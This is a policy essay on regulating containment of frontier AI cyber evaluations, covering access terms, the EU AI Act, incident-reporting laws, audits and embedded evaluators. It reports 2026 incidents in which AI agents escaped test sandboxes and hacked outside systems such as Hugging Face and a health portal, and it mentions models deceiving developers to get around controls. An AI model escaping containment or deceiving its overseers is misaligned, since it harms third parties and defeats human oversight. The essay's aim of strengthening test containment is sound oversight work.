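A company that tests a developer's unreleased model is bound mainly by the developer's terms of access. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to its rules on isolation, scope and monitoring. The rules apply in full wherever a partner runs cyber evaluations with its own harness, sandbox or agents. Ordinary customers, who use models with safeguards on, are exempt. Anthropic says it also follows the rules internally and is preparing a companion set for partners with access to Claude Mythos 5.

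Private rules like these can take effect within weeks, and the developer can enforce them by cutting off access. They also apply to evaluators that no regulator supervises. Even a government institute that wants to test a pre-release Anthropic model without safeguards must accept the company's conditions.

The weakness of these rules is that the same company writes them, judges compliance and wants the test results in time for a launch. Evaluators verify their own sandboxes, and Anthropic's published conditions do not include an inspection by anyone else. An evaluator with several customers, as Irregular had, may also have to satisfy several sets of rules, which is one reason for a common standard.

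Nothing comparable covers models that anyone can download. Frontier Security could test Kimi K3 without asking its developer, Moonshot, so no contract between them would have governed the network settings.

### The EU AI Act and its research exemption

The EU AI Act applies to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Article 55 sets extra duties for providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as carrying "systemic risk". They must evaluate these models (including by adversarial testing), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their physical infrastructure against attack. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

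The Act requires developers to attack their own models, or have others do it, but has no specific rule on containing these tests. Its cyber security duty is about protecting the model from outside threats, so it does not address the danger that the model posed to others in 2026.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories agree to report a serious cyber security breach within five days of learning that their model was involved. This is reasonable, since companies can't report what they don't know, but the deadline may never start for a company that doesn't search its records. Anthropic did search its records and still didn't find its January incident until August.

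It is disputed whether the Act covers pre-release tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider puts it on the market. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue this exempts the 2026 tests. Their argument is strongest for the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI never meant to release that model, and much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

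Exempt activities still have to comply with other EU law, and the exclusion does not cover testing "in real world conditions". A lawyer for the Commission could argue that a test became a real-world one when agents entered Hugging Face's servers, though the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which describes a planned field trial better than an accident.

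The Commission has a better argument in its 2025 guidelines, which treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with its main training run. On that reading, if a provider later releases a model, its duties also cover the tests it ran before release. This also fits the law's purpose better, because developers mostly test for dangerous abilities, and turn safeguards off, before release. The reading still leaves out models that never reach the market, however dangerous their tests are.

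The Commission may soon have to take a position. On 4 December Reuters reported, citing Bloomberg, that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies have disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems.

### Reporting duties that miss tests

A legal duty to report AI incidents can easily miss those that happen in testing. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside an evaluation designed to draw out that behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

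The exception is sensible, because researchers who test for deception find it regularly and the state would gain little from a report each time. But the definition as a whole is too narrow to cover what happened in 2026. The publicly known attacks caused no reported deaths or injuries, so a developer could plausibly conclude that it had nothing to report.

In Congress, a Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Its usefulness for internal red-teaming would depend on whether an attack that starts inside a supplier's own test counts as a security incident. A reporting duty written for ordinary intrusions covers attacks on the supplier but may not cover attacks by its models. Legislators could close that gap by adopting the agencies' definition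 of a control incident.

The UK and Australia both plan legislation. The UK government says it will amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, and to ensure that serious incidents can be properly reviewed, Infosecurity Magazine reports.

Australia's plan is broader. On 10 November the government announced that it would require frontier AI companies to maintain security controls at every stage of development, allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A new regulator would enforce these requirements with "significant penalties". There is no draft law, start date or definition of which companies would be covered.

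The Australian plan is the clearest proposal so far to regulate test environments by law, because "every stage" would include testing. It followed a review of the OpenAI agent that got into an Australian health services portal. The review recommended considering a requirement to report both misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents within a set time, and exploring protections for people who report incidents and near misses.

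The law's success could depend on those protections. Companies found most of the 2026 incidents by searching their own records, and a company that expects a fine for each discovery has a reason to search less thoroughly. Aviation handles this by offering pilots limited immunity when they report their own mistakes. Piper Alderman notes that the Australian announcement does not address limits on how the government may use information in incident reports.

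### How software security checks compliance

Financial regulation has the strictest model. Under DORA, a public authority must validate the scope of a bank's threat-led test. A bank needs the authority's approval to use its own staff as testers, and must still use outside testers for every third test. The largest banks must always use outside testers. After the test, the authority issues an attestation that other EU regulators recognise.

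AI developers could borrow this sequence, but they would have to change what the authority approves. For a capability test, the authority would have to approve the test environment and the evidence that the environment is closed.

Elsewhere, private bodies do the checking. CREST, a nonprofit that accredits security firms, recently launched a standard and accreditation for companies that test AI systems. CREST's members asked for the standard because their clients had begun using AI products. Professional Security quotes CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, as saying that buyers need to know that providers have "the right expertise and methodologies". The standard should help a bank choose someone to attack its chatbot, but a developer needs a different assurance when choosing someone to contain a model that carries out attacks.

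An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate lasts three years, with smaller audits in between. The standard includes controls on network separation, configuration and suppliers, and on keeping development, test and production environments apart. A certified organisation lists which controls apply to it and justifies leaving out the others.

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether a company's controls are well designed on a given date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests a sample to see whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months. Either type can leave out the company's suppliers, so a developer could have a clean report that excludes the outside firm running its most dangerous tests.

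### Whether a certificate would have caught the 2026 mistakes

Suppose that every organisation involved had held an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, and that its test environments had been in scope. The likely results would have been mixed:

| Failure | What an auditor might have found | A check more likely to work |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular's tests were online while customers believed they were offline | Nothing, if the open connection matched Irregular's own procedures | A web request from inside the sandbox |
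| Unknown flaws in OpenAI's package store | The shared login and broad access, but not the flaws | Removing the store's route to the internet |
| A publicly known Linux flaw on OpenAI's servers | Late patching, if the sample included that machine | An automatic check of software versions |
| AISI's deliberately open connection | A risk that AISI had accepted and not recently reviewed | A fresh decision for each new model |
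| The faulty abort command in Anthropic's January test | Probably nothing | A rehearsal of the stop procedure |

Auditors are good at finding lapses in routine security, such as unpatched machines and logins shared by too many people. Two of the five failures are of this kind. ISO/IEC 27001 also requires an organisation to reassess its risks when significant changes occur, a rule that might have prompted AISI to reconsider its open connection as models improved.

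In Irregular's case, the most useful part of a SOC 2 audit might have been the report itself, which describes the system and lists what customers must do themselves for the controls to work. A description stating that the environments normally had internet access would have contradicted what Anthropic told its models in the prompts, but someone at Anthropic would have had to read the report and notice the contradiction.

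Timing is also a problem for audits. An auditor sees a sample from a past period, whereas an evaluation may create thousands of sandboxes in an afternoon and delete them the same day. A configuration that passed in March is weak evidence about the one used in July. The result of an automatic probe at the start of each run is better evidence of the current configuration than a certificate. An auditor could still usefully check that the probes ran, that staff could not edit the results, and that a failed probe stopped the model from starting.

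### Embedded evaluators

AI companies have moved faster on a different kind of outside check, in which independent evaluators work inside the company with access to its systems. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, as well as Elon Musk, called for this in social media posts, which created no obligation.

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations responded with an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They want all frontier developers to take part, and set five conditions:

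1. Evaluators are independent and have full editorial control. They have no other significant business with the company and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
2. Each company takes in several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them publish their disagreements.
3. Evaluators can publish their findings and the terms of their access. The company may redact only for a limited time and for listed reasons, such as privacy and security.
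4. The company cannot retaliate, for example with lawsuits or by ending an evaluator's funding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the Hugging Face attack, published before the letter, would have failed at least the conditions on access and redaction. The investigators also accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which would probably have passed because it did not depend on what they found.

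Later agreements come closer to meeting the conditions. In October Anthropic gave four METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto their reports. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with its own agreed scope. These groups publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The agreed scope is the weak point, because OpenAI's earlier limits kept investigators from examining why its barrier had failed.

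Some of the letter's signatories work for organisations that stand to gain from embedding, including METR and Transluce, so there is reason to look for outside support for the conditions, though most of them resemble those financial auditors already accept. The signatories also call for making such terms standard and enforceable, and give the Forum's own AEF-1 standard as an example.

Embedded evaluators could have found some of the 2026 faults. An evaluator with an employee's access to OpenAI's security channels might have asked in June why an attack test was still running after an alert. Evaluators would have been less likely to discover Irregular's open connection because it was at another company. The letter's request for evaluators to examine developers' operational practices should cover how a developer supervises the firms that test its models.

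### The case against heavy requirements

Fixed costs fall hardest on small organisations, which spread them over fewer tests. In a hypothetical case where certification, audits and the staff time they take cost an evaluator £60,000 a year, a firm that runs 300 tests a year would pay £200 per test, while a university group that runs six would pay £10,000 per test and might stop testing.

Losing small evaluators would be a safety problem as well as a commercial one. Developers would choose from a few large firms that depend on those developers for most of their income. This is the opposite of what the Forum's letter asks for, and a shared mistake like Irregular's would do more damage.

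Evidence rules also create legal work and security risks. The American practices call for preserving model weights, training checkpoints, reasoning records and rejected tool calls after an incident. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile this with their privacy and data retention duties before an incident happens. A small evaluator may have no lawyer to do this, and a larger store of transcripts gives an intruder more to steal.

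Rules can also go out of date. If a regulator had required a particular sandbox technology in 2025, evaluators might still have been using it to comply in 2026, after capable models had made it inadequate. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks made a broader version of this argument, warning that "heavy-handed regulation" could stifle British competitiveness, though she also praised the government's focus on incident reporting.

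These are good arguments against a single demanding standard for all red-teaming, but much weaker ones against a few requirements for the small number of tests in which a capable model has attack tools and reduced safeguards. ASD limits its guidance to roughly those tests. A person who sends prompts to a model without tools would need no certificate.

The most important requirements are also cheap. Testing whether a website opens from inside the sandbox costs almost nothing, and so do a written list of targets and a phone number that someone answers at night. The hardened environment is expensive, but developers already lend evaluators the model and could lend a tested sandbox too. Evaluators would then depend on the developer's engineering, so they should be free to inspect the environment, attack it and publish what they find.
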